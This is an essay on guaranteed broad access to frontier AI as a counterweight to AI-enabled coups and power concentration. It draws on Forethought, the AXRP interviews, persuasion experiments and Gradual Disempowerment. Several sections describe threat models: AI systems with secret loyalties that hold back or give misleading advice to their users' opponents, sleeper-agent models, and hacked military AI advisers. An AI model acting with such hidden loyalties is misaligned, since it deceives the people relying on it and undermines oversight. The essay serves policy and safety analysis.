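# Guaranteed broad access to frontier AI as a check on concentrated power

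## Background: the proposal and the worry behind it

Guaranteed broad access to frontier AI is a proposal to ensure that legislatures, opposition parties, courts, journalists and citizens can use AI systems comparable to those that AI companies and rulers use. Its supporters fear power concentration, in which a small group gains control of a state or society and others can no longer check its power. They hope that opponents with AI of similar strength could notice such an attempt and resist it.

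Suppose a governing party wants to rewrite the election law before the next election. Its staff have a model that the developer has not yet released to the public, and can run thousands of copies of it overnight. Some copies search the constitution and case law for gaps, some draft the bill, and others work out what a court or a newspaper will object to. The opposition party has a few good lawyers and a subscription to an older model. It may still win the vote in parliament, but by the time it first reads the bill, the government will already have prepared for the appeal.

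Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI, described in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, how AI could help a head of state dismantle a democracy from within. He said this usually involves a drawn-out struggle, in which the leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to centralise power, while the institutions that still check the leader push back. If the leader's side controls very powerful AI and can deny similarly powerful AI to its opponents, it gains a large strategic advantage. Broad access would prevent the leader's side from denying its opponents that AI.

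### Obedient systems and the need for cooperation

The election-law example depends only on one side having better AI than the other. Davidson's other worry is about the people who now carry out a leader's orders, and it starts from a goal of AI safety researchers.

Much alignment research aims at intent alignment, which means making an AI system do what its controller wants. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, described it on AXRP (2021) as "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". The definition leaves open who "you" is, so a system could be intent-aligned with a hospital, a ministry or a would-be dictator. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses nearly the same narrow sense and treats which goals an AI system should serve as a separate, ethical question.

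The argument from intent alignment to concentrated power then runs roughly as follows:

1. Taking power, or keeping it against resistance, requires the work of many people: soldiers, police, civil servants, engineers.
2. Those people can refuse, stall, resign or talk to a journalist, and anyone who plans an abuse of power has to reckon with that.
3. AI systems may come to do much of the same work.
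4. If those systems are intent-aligned with one person or a small group, they will do the work without the refusals.
5. So that person or group will need the consent of far fewer people.

The history behind the argument is its strongest part. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might seize a state with AI, both start from the observation that even dictators today rely on other people. Davidson's example is Ghana, where dissatisfaction after a military coup spread so widely through society that the rulers handed power back to a more democratic government. He attributes this to soldiers being part of the wider society. In the United States, he adds, military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president would find it very hard to get their help in an illegal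 seizure of power. Soldiers' ability to refuse is still an imperfect check, since many coups have succeeded with human soldiers. A minority of the armed forces can be enough, because each soldier is trying to guess which side the others will back.

The assumption that AI could replace these people is much more speculative. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI would need to be far more capable than it was then to raise the risk of coups notably. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reason about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive work, and stipulate that it is powerful enough to dominate humanity. Anyone who doubts that such systems are coming soon will give the argument less weight. But AI would not have to replace everyone. Davidson suggests that a tenth of an automated military might be enough for a coup, if that tenth were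 secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Operators cannot use AI to carry out a plan unless it acts on their goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore argue that a misuse catastrophe seems to depend on AI that is sufficiently aligned, though how much alignment is sufficient varies by context. Forethought allows for an exception in which an AI system that only pretended to be aligned might carry out a coup and then turn on its leaders. The same logic applies, in a milder form, to ordinary organisations. According to *The Alignment Trap*, well-aligned AI could let companies and states function as unified organisms, without the limits that come with organising humans. Some of those limits are a nuisance, but others guard against abuse, as when an official asks for an order in writing.

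Obedience to one person is not inevitable, because developers could train an AI system to follow the law and refuse unlawful orders. Such a system would take over part of the role that a reluctant soldier plays now. It is unclear whether developers will do this. Davidson thinks current US law might allow the military to program its robots simply to follow the commander in chief. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) leaves open whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can permit the kind of disobedience that humans are capable of.

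Alignment research is still needed, because a very capable AI system that pursued its own goals might seek power for itself. Preventing this is a large part of why people work on alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "AGI alignment dilemma" for the problem that misaligned AGI risks a takeover by AI, while aligned AGI risks a takeover by whoever controls it. They ultimately regard this as a tradeoff that depends on circumstances and needs empirical study. They think some kinds of alignment could in principle avoid making misuse easier, but they suspect that many current techniques do make it easier. To reduce the risk from aligned AGI, they call for technical controls and "especially good governance".

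One proposal is that measures that spread power should improve as alignment improves. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists some that directly affect who can give orders, such as capping the autonomous force that any one human can command or requiring several parties to authorise its use. *AI-enabled power grabs*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes monitoring how AI companies use their own systems, publishing how those systems are supposed to behave, and sharing powerful capabilities among many parties. Broad access belongs in that last category. It addresses a different part of the problem from the other measures, because it tries to make a ruler's opponents more capable and does nothing to make the ruler's AI less obedient.

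### How people reach a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. A model can lose the label within months if a better one appears.

Few organisations can build a frontier model. The computer scientist Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version in the billions of dollars, and says that the universities behind many of the founding breakthroughs are now essentially unable to get computing power on that scale. The best-known builders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces in a 2025 count cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Their share of business use is only a rough guide to who can build such models, but it shows how few suppliers most firms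 depend on.

A new model is normally used first inside the company that made it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the developing organisation. The internal version may have wider permissions than the one customers later get, such as permission to run code or change files on company systems, and it may have weaker safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, namely training it to refuse them, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring what users do with it. Forethought reports that employees of AI developers get access to "helpful-only" models, which have few of these safeguards.

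Outsiders can reach the model in several ways. Most people use a chat product, a website or app where they type a question and get an answer. Businesses and programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive the results. In both cases the model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can watch for abuse, change the terms, and close accounts.

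The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China have both released models this way. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run the model privately and modify it. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them.

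Trusted access sits between general release and keeping a model inside the company. The developer gives a capability only to users it has vetted, usually with identity checks and monitoring. For example, a hospital's security team might get help finding flaws in the hospital's own software, a request the public chat product would refuse. An important question for this proposal is who decides which users count as trusted. A parliamentary committee that wants to investigate the government would be in an uncomfortable position if it had to apply to that government for vetting.

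Running a model through any channel takes computing power, called inference compute. Training the model takes a much larger burst of computing. Inference compute limits how many copies can work at once and how long each can work on a problem. Two organisations with identical rights to the same model can still be very unequal if one can afford to run ten copies and the other ten thousand.

The limit also affects individuals. Tech Policy Press' *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* describes a hypothetical taqueria owner in Laredo, Texas, named Maria. Her landlord's attorney has used AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer to deny her claim, and her largest competitor to cut costs and undercut her prices. Her own free chatbot stops after five exchanges. The proposed remedy is a monthly allowance of tokens, the small units of text by which providers meter model use,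 which she could spend on any certified model.

Maria can't use AI enough, whereas the opposition party in the first example lacks several things at once. The term "comparable access" therefore means access close to the developer's or ruler's own in model, permissions, computing power, tools and timing.

### Who would get access, and what stands in the way

Most of the outsiders in these proposals are counterweights, meaning independent institutions that can detect, contest or block an abuse of power. The familiar ones are legislatures, courts, opposition parties and the press. Forethought's list for sensitive capabilities also includes auditors, representatives of all political parties, and foreign governments. Citizens are included partly as voters and partly as people who, like Maria, deal with a landlord and an insurer. Some proposals would also reduce everyone's dependence on the companies.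 *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes an "AI Public Option", a set of models that serve the public interest and could guarantee universal access, much as public roads and the postal service do.

Three difficulties stand in the way of nearly every version: delay, misuse and revocability.

Access lag is the time between a developer starting to use a capability and a given outsider getting access to it. Forethought estimates that internal deployment usually starts months before outside release. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may increasingly hold back outside release to gain a competitive edge, and may never release some systems. A lag of some months is tolerable when a party wants help with a budget debate. It is more serious if AI speeds up AI research, because the developer's capabilities could then advance a long way in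 that time.

The risk of misuse makes supporters of access hesitate. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) raises alarm about centralised AI, but concedes that very powerful AI has to give up at least one of openness to all, anonymity for its users, and safety. Its example is help with synthesising a pathogen, which nobody can responsibly give to an unverified stranger. Spreading access could also multiply the danger it is meant to reduce, because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe, each user of an AGI with several users might try to dominate everyone else with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is "automatically safe", and that the results depend on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

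Whoever grants access can usually revoke it, and the government or a developer may most want to do so when an opposition party most needs access. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues more generally that power-seeking people in authority might remove protections that others put in place once those become inconvenient. The US government has already restricted access suddenly for security reasons. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* recounts that the administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 afterwards appeared to go only to a small set of US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, accepts that the executive should be able to restrict a model temporarily, but wants disclosure requirements and judicial review to limit that power.

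Open weights are the only form of access that nobody can revoke, because people can run a downloaded model on machines the developer does not control. The developer also cannot monitor what happens on those machines, which makes open weights the hardest form of access to reconcile with preventing misuse. Open weights also do not prevent delay, because the government may already have a newer model than the one others have downloaded.

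## Why sharing capabilities might check power, and where the argument can fail

Jeremy Howard, a defender of open-weight models, made an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of frontier models. He reasoned that because somebody can always find a harmful use for a general-purpose model, a regulator who insists on safety will have to keep the public away from the model itself. The public will get a narrow service, such as a chat window, while the company's staff keep the full model, which they can adapt to new tasks and use to build its successor. If AI becomes very powerful, Howard argued, this will divide society into "haves" and "have-nots", and he expected the haves to include people who had stolen a copy of the model.

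Howard's alternative drew on the Enlightenment, when thinkers asked what would happen if everyone got an education or the vote. He asked, "What if everyone got access to the full power of AI?" He thought most people would use it to create and protect, and that experts throughout society would spot threats that a handful of people at one company would miss.

This already contains the central idea of guaranteed access, that people can protect themselves from the powerful if they have the same tools. Howard was confident largely because most people are not what he called "Bad Guys". That reasoning works for threats a majority can contain, but less well where a single attacker could do enormous damage, so later supporters of sharing would withhold some capabilities from the public.

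### Forethought's three risk factors

Howard said little about how anyone would actually seize power with AI. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked this out in Forethought's report of April 2025. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at skills useful for taking power, such as strategy, persuasion, cyber offence and weapons development, and describe three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty: the AI systems that replace soldiers or officials openly put one leader's orders first.
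- Secret loyalty: AI systems appear to serve an institution while covertly working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built them.
- Exclusive access: only a few people can use the strongest capabilities at all.

Sharing capabilities directly counters exclusive access. Forethought argues that if everyone had the strongest capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because "different actors could keep each other in check". But it expects capabilities to become concentrated by default, because rising training costs, government centralisation and AI that speeds up AI research could leave one or two projects far ahead. Human researchers at AI projects need the best models to do their jobs today, but an executive could withdraw that access once AI systems did the research. Executives might also hide how good their models were. When Forethought's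 report came out, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

Sharing helps only indirectly against secret loyalty, by giving auditors better tools. A chief executive whose engineers are mostly AI systems could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would help build the one after it, and so on, until a descendant ran a ministry's software or an army's drones. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, though Forethought judged this kind of deception basic and easy to discover in 2025. Auditors might miss a more sophisticated version if their own AI is weaker than the company's, which sharing would fix. They might also miss it if the company doesn't let them see the training data and the model's internal workings, and a stronger AI assistant would then be of limited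 use. Even if auditors miss the loyalty at first, Davidson remarked on AXRP that someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. He thought this prospect could deter an executive.

Sharing capabilities does very little to counter singular loyalty. An opposition leader with an excellent AI adviser still cannot change whose orders the president's drones obey. Davidson told AXRP that a leader could probably carry out a coup through singular loyalty alone, without a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious once the robots are loyal. He said it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access would also be enough by itself. He thought the most obvious use of a lead in strategy would be to get loyal systems into place, for instance by asking the AI how to win the political fight over military procurement.

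So broad access helps most early, while a would-be autocrat still has to win arguments, elections and lawsuits. It can also fail if the AI system is secretly loyal to one person or group. Forethought points out that such a system could work at full strength for them, hold back when assisting others, and give their opponents misleading advice. An opposition party might then nominally have the same model as the government but get worse answers from it.

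The likelihood of any of this is very uncertain. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at around 10 percent, and described the number as "very made up".

Forethought's remark about actors keeping each other in check contains at least four claims, and sharing protects people only if all of them hold:

1. A group can turn a lead in strategy, persuasion, cyber or AI research into political power.
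2. The lead gives power because others lack the same capability.
3. Institutions with comparable capability can detect an abuse of power and resist it.
4. Those institutions stay independent and use the capability for that purpose.

### Turning better AI into political power

The most concrete evidence for such a lead concerns persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The software randomly assigned each participant to one of several frontier models, a human persuader, or a control chat about a non-political topic.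 The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Relative to the control chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 7.2 for the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Their score rose to 9.7, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and they still trailed the AI in that experiment by 4.1 points.

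The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinion moved, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

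The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

These results are strong evidence that AI can beat skilled people at changing minds in a text chat. They are weaker evidence about political power, partly because the experiments did not measure votes and most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to detect. The effect on donations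 was no longer detectable either. A campaign could avoid some of this fading by talking to voters in the last week before an election, but it would have to get them to open the conversation and stay in it, which the researchers paid people to do.

This evidence also doesn't fully support the case for comparable access, because the experiments compared AI with people, not a campaign using the newest model with one using last year's. The results therefore apply mainly to a party that has no AI at all. That party is at a real disadvantage, since eight hours of coaching for champion debaters did not close the gap. How much a party loses by being a few months behind is still an open question.

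There is much less evidence on strategy. In 2025 Davidson expected AI to learn strategic planning later than skills such as coding and mathematics, where training can use an automatic signal of success. A political plan takes years to play out in a complicated society, and it is hard to tell afterwards why it worked. Forethought concedes it is unclear how large an advantage AI would have over humans in campaigning and political dealmaking. It still recommends sharing these skills widely, arguing that they could be dangerous in one person's hands and that sharing them seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

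The route from cyber capability to power is clearer. Soldiers tend to back the side they expect to win, so plotters with a large lead in hacking could break into military communications and make it look as if they had already won. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military relies on and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. A lead in AI research could matter most, because a developer could use it to extend its lead in every other capability.

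### When both sides have the same AI

In a contest of arguments, an advantage mostly depends on the other side lacking it. If two campaigns use equally persuasive models, voters hear a capable case for each side, and the result again depends on the candidates, the money and the mood of the country. But both campaigns may get their models from the same company. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could tilt such a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The suppliers would then gain influence even if users had perfectly equal access.

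Rulers also have resources that no access scheme provides, such as police, tax revenue and records about citizens. Equal access to AI could increase the advantage these resources give them. According to Forethought, governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected laws against political opponents and watch many more people, while an opposition party with the same model would have no unused police powers to draw on.

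This objection is stronger if AI multiplies each person's output than if it acts as extra staff. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has 1,000 skilled staff and the opposition has 50. If AI triples each person's output, the government can do the work of 3,000 people and the opposition the work of 150. The ratio is still 20 to 1, but the government may now be able to investigate every critic, where before it had to choose. If instead each side gets 2,000 AI workers, the totals are 3,000 and 2,050, and the government's lead falls to less than 1.5 to 1.

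Whether equal access narrows the gap depends on the task. Legal research and budget analysis resemble the extra-staff case because a small party mainly lacks skilled people and the material is often public. Surveillance resembles the multiplying case because it needs data and authority that only the state has. The extra-staff case also assumes that both sides can afford to run the same number of copies, which a right to use the same model does not guarantee.

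Supporters of access can fairly reply that the government will use AI in any case, and that the opposition is better off if it has AI too. The objection is then a reason to want legal limits on state surveillance in addition to shared access, but not a reason for the opposition to turn access down.

### Two contests with an equally equipped opposition

Suppose a president wants control of the election commission but lacks the votes for a new law. His staff ask an AI system to find a way to get it under existing law. It finds an old statute that lets a minister fill vacancies temporarily without parliament's consent, and a budget rule that lets the same minister abolish posts and create new ones. Neither looks alarming, but together they would let the president replace the whole commission in a month. Forethought's list of uses for exclusive access to AI includes this kind of manoeuvre, in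 which a leader exploits loopholes and dismantles checks while keeping plausible deniability.

Statutes and court judgments are public, so an opposition with comparable access can run the same search. It might ask for the twenty most damaging ways to take over the commission and find the two provisions before the president uses them. It could then publish the scheme, which would make it hard for the president to present the first dismissal as routine, and have a legal challenge ready to file on the morning of that dismissal. Judges could use AI to check the government's claims about precedent in hours instead of weeks.

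The president keeps some advantages. He needs only one route, while the opposition has to prepare for many. He also knows his own plan, can read confidential government documents and chooses the day. Sometimes the statute does allow what he wants. The opposition will learn this from a good model, but only a legislative majority can change the law. Even then, the opposition has a warning and an issue to campaign on. Comparable access turns a surprise move into a dispute that judges and voters can still settle, provided that the president obeys the judges and holds the election.

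The same opposition would do much worse against a leader who already commands obedient armed systems. In a scenario Davidson described on AXRP, tension between the United States and China leads the US military to deploy AI-controlled robots in a hurry. The president insists that they follow the commander in chief, as drones always have, and overrides people who object that this makes a coup possible. He then gradually starts to ignore the checks on his power. When protesters gather, he orders the machines to send them home. He fires or jails officials who refuse to cooperate, and it becomes increasingly clear that nobody can stop him.

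At that point the legislature's AI can draft articles of impeachment and the court's AI can help write a flawless order, but neither body has anyone to enforce them. Filan asked why other people would not use their own AI to stop the president. Davidson answered that the government controls the hardware, so outsiders cannot load their software onto its robots. Similarly, an outside AI system could analyse an automated government agency's decisions and make recommendations, but it would have no legal authority to act.

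Even robots trained to obey the law might not help the opposition much. Forethought suggests that military leaders could use AI to craft legal justifications that the robots would accept. The opposition's AI might write a better rebuttal but have no way to show it to the robots. Opponents with strong hacking tools could try to seize the robots, but whoever broke in would then control an army, and Forethought counts hacking military AI as a route to a coup.

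The opposition has to act before the robots arrive. Legislators and independent testers could use strong AI to look for situations in which a proposed system would obey an illegal order, and Forethought wants many independent parties to test military AI in this way before anyone deploys it. Davidson also suggested that two developers could train their systems separately and have them audit each other. One company's AI might control a robot while another's could shut it down. This safeguard needs at least two developers of similar strength, so giving the public chatbot accounts would not provide it.

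Early obstacles may also matter even if a determined leader could eventually remove them. Forethought thinks that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. If so, a legislature that routinely uses good AI to check the president's legal plans and military contracts might deter most attempts.

### Whether the counterweights stay independent

Access to capable AI may not check a leader's power if the institution using it is loyal to him. If a leader fills a constitutional court with loyalists, a frontier model will help them write better-argued judgments in his favour. Davidson's best example of a complete slide from democracy to autocracy is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that observers widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. The process went back and forth, and the future autocrat's opponents had him in jail at one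 stage, but he got out, won an election and dismantled the checks on his power. Davidson also cites Hungary, where the government removed checks gradually.

Supporters can reply that access should be spread so widely that no leader could capture everyone who has it. Forethought would give the same level of access as the head of state to trusted outsiders, including journalists, academics, political parties and foreign governments. A leader who controls the appointment of judges may have no influence over a foreign newspaper, but that newspaper cannot strike down a law. Few bodies have the formal authority to stop a leader, and a leader who wants to remove limits on his power will target them. Wide access therefore protects the ability to detect abuse better than the power to block it.

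An independent opposition may also misuse its AI. Parties want to win, so if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, a party with a very persuasive model has a reason to be careless with the facts. Two parties with such models could check each other's power and still leave voters worse informed.

Citizens are the last counterweight, and AI may weaken their position whatever tools they have. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue tend to be less accountable than those that depend on taxing their people. Forethought expects that large tax receipts from AI companies could have a similar effect, since leaders would lose an economic reason to keep citizens prosperous.

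### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its institutions through small, ordinary improvements in AI, without anyone plotting to seize power.

Their argument starts from two reasons why economies and states serve people as well as they do now. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work. Labour receives around 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy, so firms largely employ people to make things that people want. States likewise need citizens who work and pay taxes. If AI systems do most of the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and so do the spending that guides firms and the taxes that give governments a reason to care whether citizens do well. Competition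 drives the change, because a company that keeps humans in charge of every decision loses business to one that does not. Firms that grow rich on AI can also lobby against laws that would slow the replacement of people.

Citizens could lose their leverage over the state even if everyone had access to frontier AI. Suppose every household, business and ministry has the best model available. A baker uses it to set prices. Her competitor lets it run his whole bakery and undercuts her, so she automates hers too. The tax office replaces its clerks, and the government comes to rely on revenue from automated firms. Everyone has used their access freely and for sensible reasons. Twenty years later, citizens still have their votes and their AI assistants, but they can no longer strike, and the state hardly depends on their earnings. Broad access might even speed up this process, because it lets every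 organisation automate at once.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which people stay well off through redistribution or ownership of capital while their share of economic decisions shrinks. This loss would be hard to recognise because incomes would rise, everyone would have excellent AI, and a policy of access for all would look like a success by the usual measures.

Supporters of broad access can correctly answer that they never meant it to solve this problem. Their four claims concern someone who abuses power and someone else who could stop them, and here there may be no abuser. They can also say that access would help people notice what was happening. For example, a voter with a good AI assistant can follow a national budget in a way that few can today. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing would be enough, because attempts to protect human influence in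 one area run into pressure from the others. They write that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI catastrophe that takes *Gradual Disempowerment* as one of its two main targets, argues that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled before it could do most jobs, employers and governments would still need people, who would therefore keep their leverage. If progress does continue that far, preserving human influence would require decisions about taxes, who owns the automated firms and which choices people should keep for themselves.

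## What comparable access would consist of

Broad access may not stop people from gradually losing influence, but it could still help an opposition resist a would-be autocrat, depending on what the opposition gets. A government could buy every member of parliament a chatbot subscription and announce that the legislature now has the same AI as the president. Both might use a model with the same name and still not have comparable access.

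### From reading logs to holding the weights

If a developer does not share a powerful capability with trusted outsiders, Forethought says it should at least save the logs and transcripts of its use and show them to several of those outsiders. A legislative committee could then discover that the president's staff had spent a week asking how to replace the election commission. But the committee could not ask the model its own questions, so it would have to work out a response with whatever weaker AI it had.

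Logs are also hard to read in bulk. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the work inside AI companies. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, to people. A committee with the same records would need a capable model to sift them, or would have to trust the developer's selection. Forethought adds that some misuse can be seen only across many sessions, and that reviewers need to know a user's official duties to recognise it.

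A public product lets people ask the model their own questions, with safeguards and usually a cap on use. This is enough for much of what a small party needs, such as help with a budget debate. But the safeguards can hinder defensive work, because someone who wants to close a gap in the constitution may ask the same question about how to exploit it as someone who wants to use it.

In a vetted tier, the developer relaxes some refusals for vetted users, perhaps in only one field. Permission to look for flaws in the legislature's own network would not help a committee test whether a proposed military system would obey an illegal order.

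A helpful-only model does not refuse requests, so protection depends on whoever monitors its use. Forethought suggests that developers offer such models only through an API that logs every request, or only after several people have approved. It also suggests not making them at all, which would create parity by taking an advantage away from the chief executive, without giving anything to the opposition. But staff often fine-tune models during ordinary research, and this can remove safeguards. If one person did this in secret, only that person would have a model without safeguards.

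People who hold a model's weights have the most control over it, since nobody can monitor their use or take the model back. But holding the weights doesn't let them see what the president is doing with his copy, which the committee with the logs would know. An institution that wants to check a ruler may therefore need both the weights and access to the logs.

### How two users of the same model can differ

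The legislature and the president's office could have contracts for the same model, on what look like the same terms, and still end up with very different AI.

The president's office may have a different version of a model from parliament's, such as an internal release that the developer has not yet sold to anyone else. A parliamentary clerk would probably find this hard to check. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for publicly funded AI infrastructure, report that even researchers often cannot verify which version of a model they are testing, or whether it matches the one in everyday use.

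Permissions cover what the model will help with, which systems it can act on, and who monitors its use. The president's copy might file documents and run software while the legislature's copy only answers questions. Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, arguing that it makes them more productive or reduces legal liability. Heads of state could cite national security. An unmonitored user can explore plans that a monitored user would not risk typing.

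The two offices may also have very different amounts of inference compute.

Tools and private data matter because a model that can search case law and read a ministry's files gives better answers than the same model working from memory. Tan and colleagues observe that companies that publish a model's weights often withhold the later training and software connections that make the model useful. They expect the gap between "available weights" and "usable systems" to widen as AI products become more complex.

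Finally, the two sides may get the model at different times. If the government starts using it in March and the opposition gets the same model in November, the opposition has gone eight months without it. How much that delay matters depends on how much the government can do in the meantime.

### The ruler's own access as the standard

Forethought argues that if developers do not release general-purpose skills such as legal work, strategy and persuasion to the public, trusted outsiders should get the same level of access to them as the head of state and the executives of the AI project.

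Comparable access is measured against what those in power have, so if the president's office gets a better model or ten times the computing power, the outsiders' entitlement rises too. A law that promised parliament "a frontier model" might fall short within months. The standard does not apply to everything. Forethought, for example, wants several government bodies to oversee military AI without sharing it widely.

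The comparison with executives matters because companies have begun to give outsiders something close to an employee's access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave it to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compared the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

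METR gets much more access than a customer does, but not enough to meet Forethought's standard. Anthropic compares METR's access with that of its risk teams, whereas Forethought worries that executives will have capabilities their own employees lack. If a chief executive ran a private project without the risk teams' knowledge, an evaluator with the same access as those teams might not know about it either.

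METR's access also serves a different purpose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself, whereas an opposition party needs to be able to do what the government can do. A separate METR review, published in November 2026, shows how different understanding a system can be from being able to use it. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the material included benchmark scores for unreleased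 models. Legislators can learn from METR's report that Anthropic is speeding up, but the report doesn't give them access to the unreleased models.

Outsiders also need to know what the ruler has before they can ask for the same. Forethought therefore wants AI projects to tell at least trusted outsiders who uses their systems, for what, and with how much computing power. There is little agreed practice to build on. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what information evaluators inside an AI company should see.

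### Counting the agents

Sharing a model achieves less if a few people hold the inference compute needed to get the best performance out of it. Forethought says that a small group may then still have exclusive access to dangerous strategic skills. It is more explicit about AI research, saying that no small group of executives should be far ahead of everyone else, "either via access to better models or access to more compute".

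A figure from Anthropic shows how large the difference can be. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If they run around the clock, that is 720,000 agent-hours a day.

Now suppose a legislature has exactly the same model, and each of its 500 staff runs two agents for an eight-hour working day. That makes 8,000 agent-hours, so the developer has 90 times as many. The legislature's figures are assumptions chosen for illustration, and the ratio moves a good deal when they change:

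| Legislature's assumed use | Agent-hours a day | Developer's total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 50 staff, 2 agents each, 8 hours | 800 | 900 |
| 500 staff, 2 agents each, 8 hours | 8,000 | 90 |
| 500 staff, 2 agents each, 24 hours | 24,000 | 30 |
| 500 staff, 10 agents each, 8 hours | 40,000 | 18 |
| 500 staff, 10 agents each, 24 hours | 120,000 | 6 |
| 500 staff, 60 agents each, 24 hours | 720,000 | 1 |

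Running agents overnight cuts the gap to a third without new staff. Closing it fully would take 60 agents per person, day and night, and someone would have to check their output. The Decoder notes that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Review could limit a legislature in the same way well before it reached the bottom row of the table, especially if its members want to stand behind every claim they make in a debate.

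Anthropic's agents are building AI, and nothing suggests that any of them is working against a parliament. The number of agents doesn't measure how much work each one does in an hour, and a government could have far less computing power than a developer, or more. Still, about 330 of those agents, or 1.1 percent, would match everything the legislature runs in a day. If an executive diverted that many to a political project, few people would notice the change in the total.

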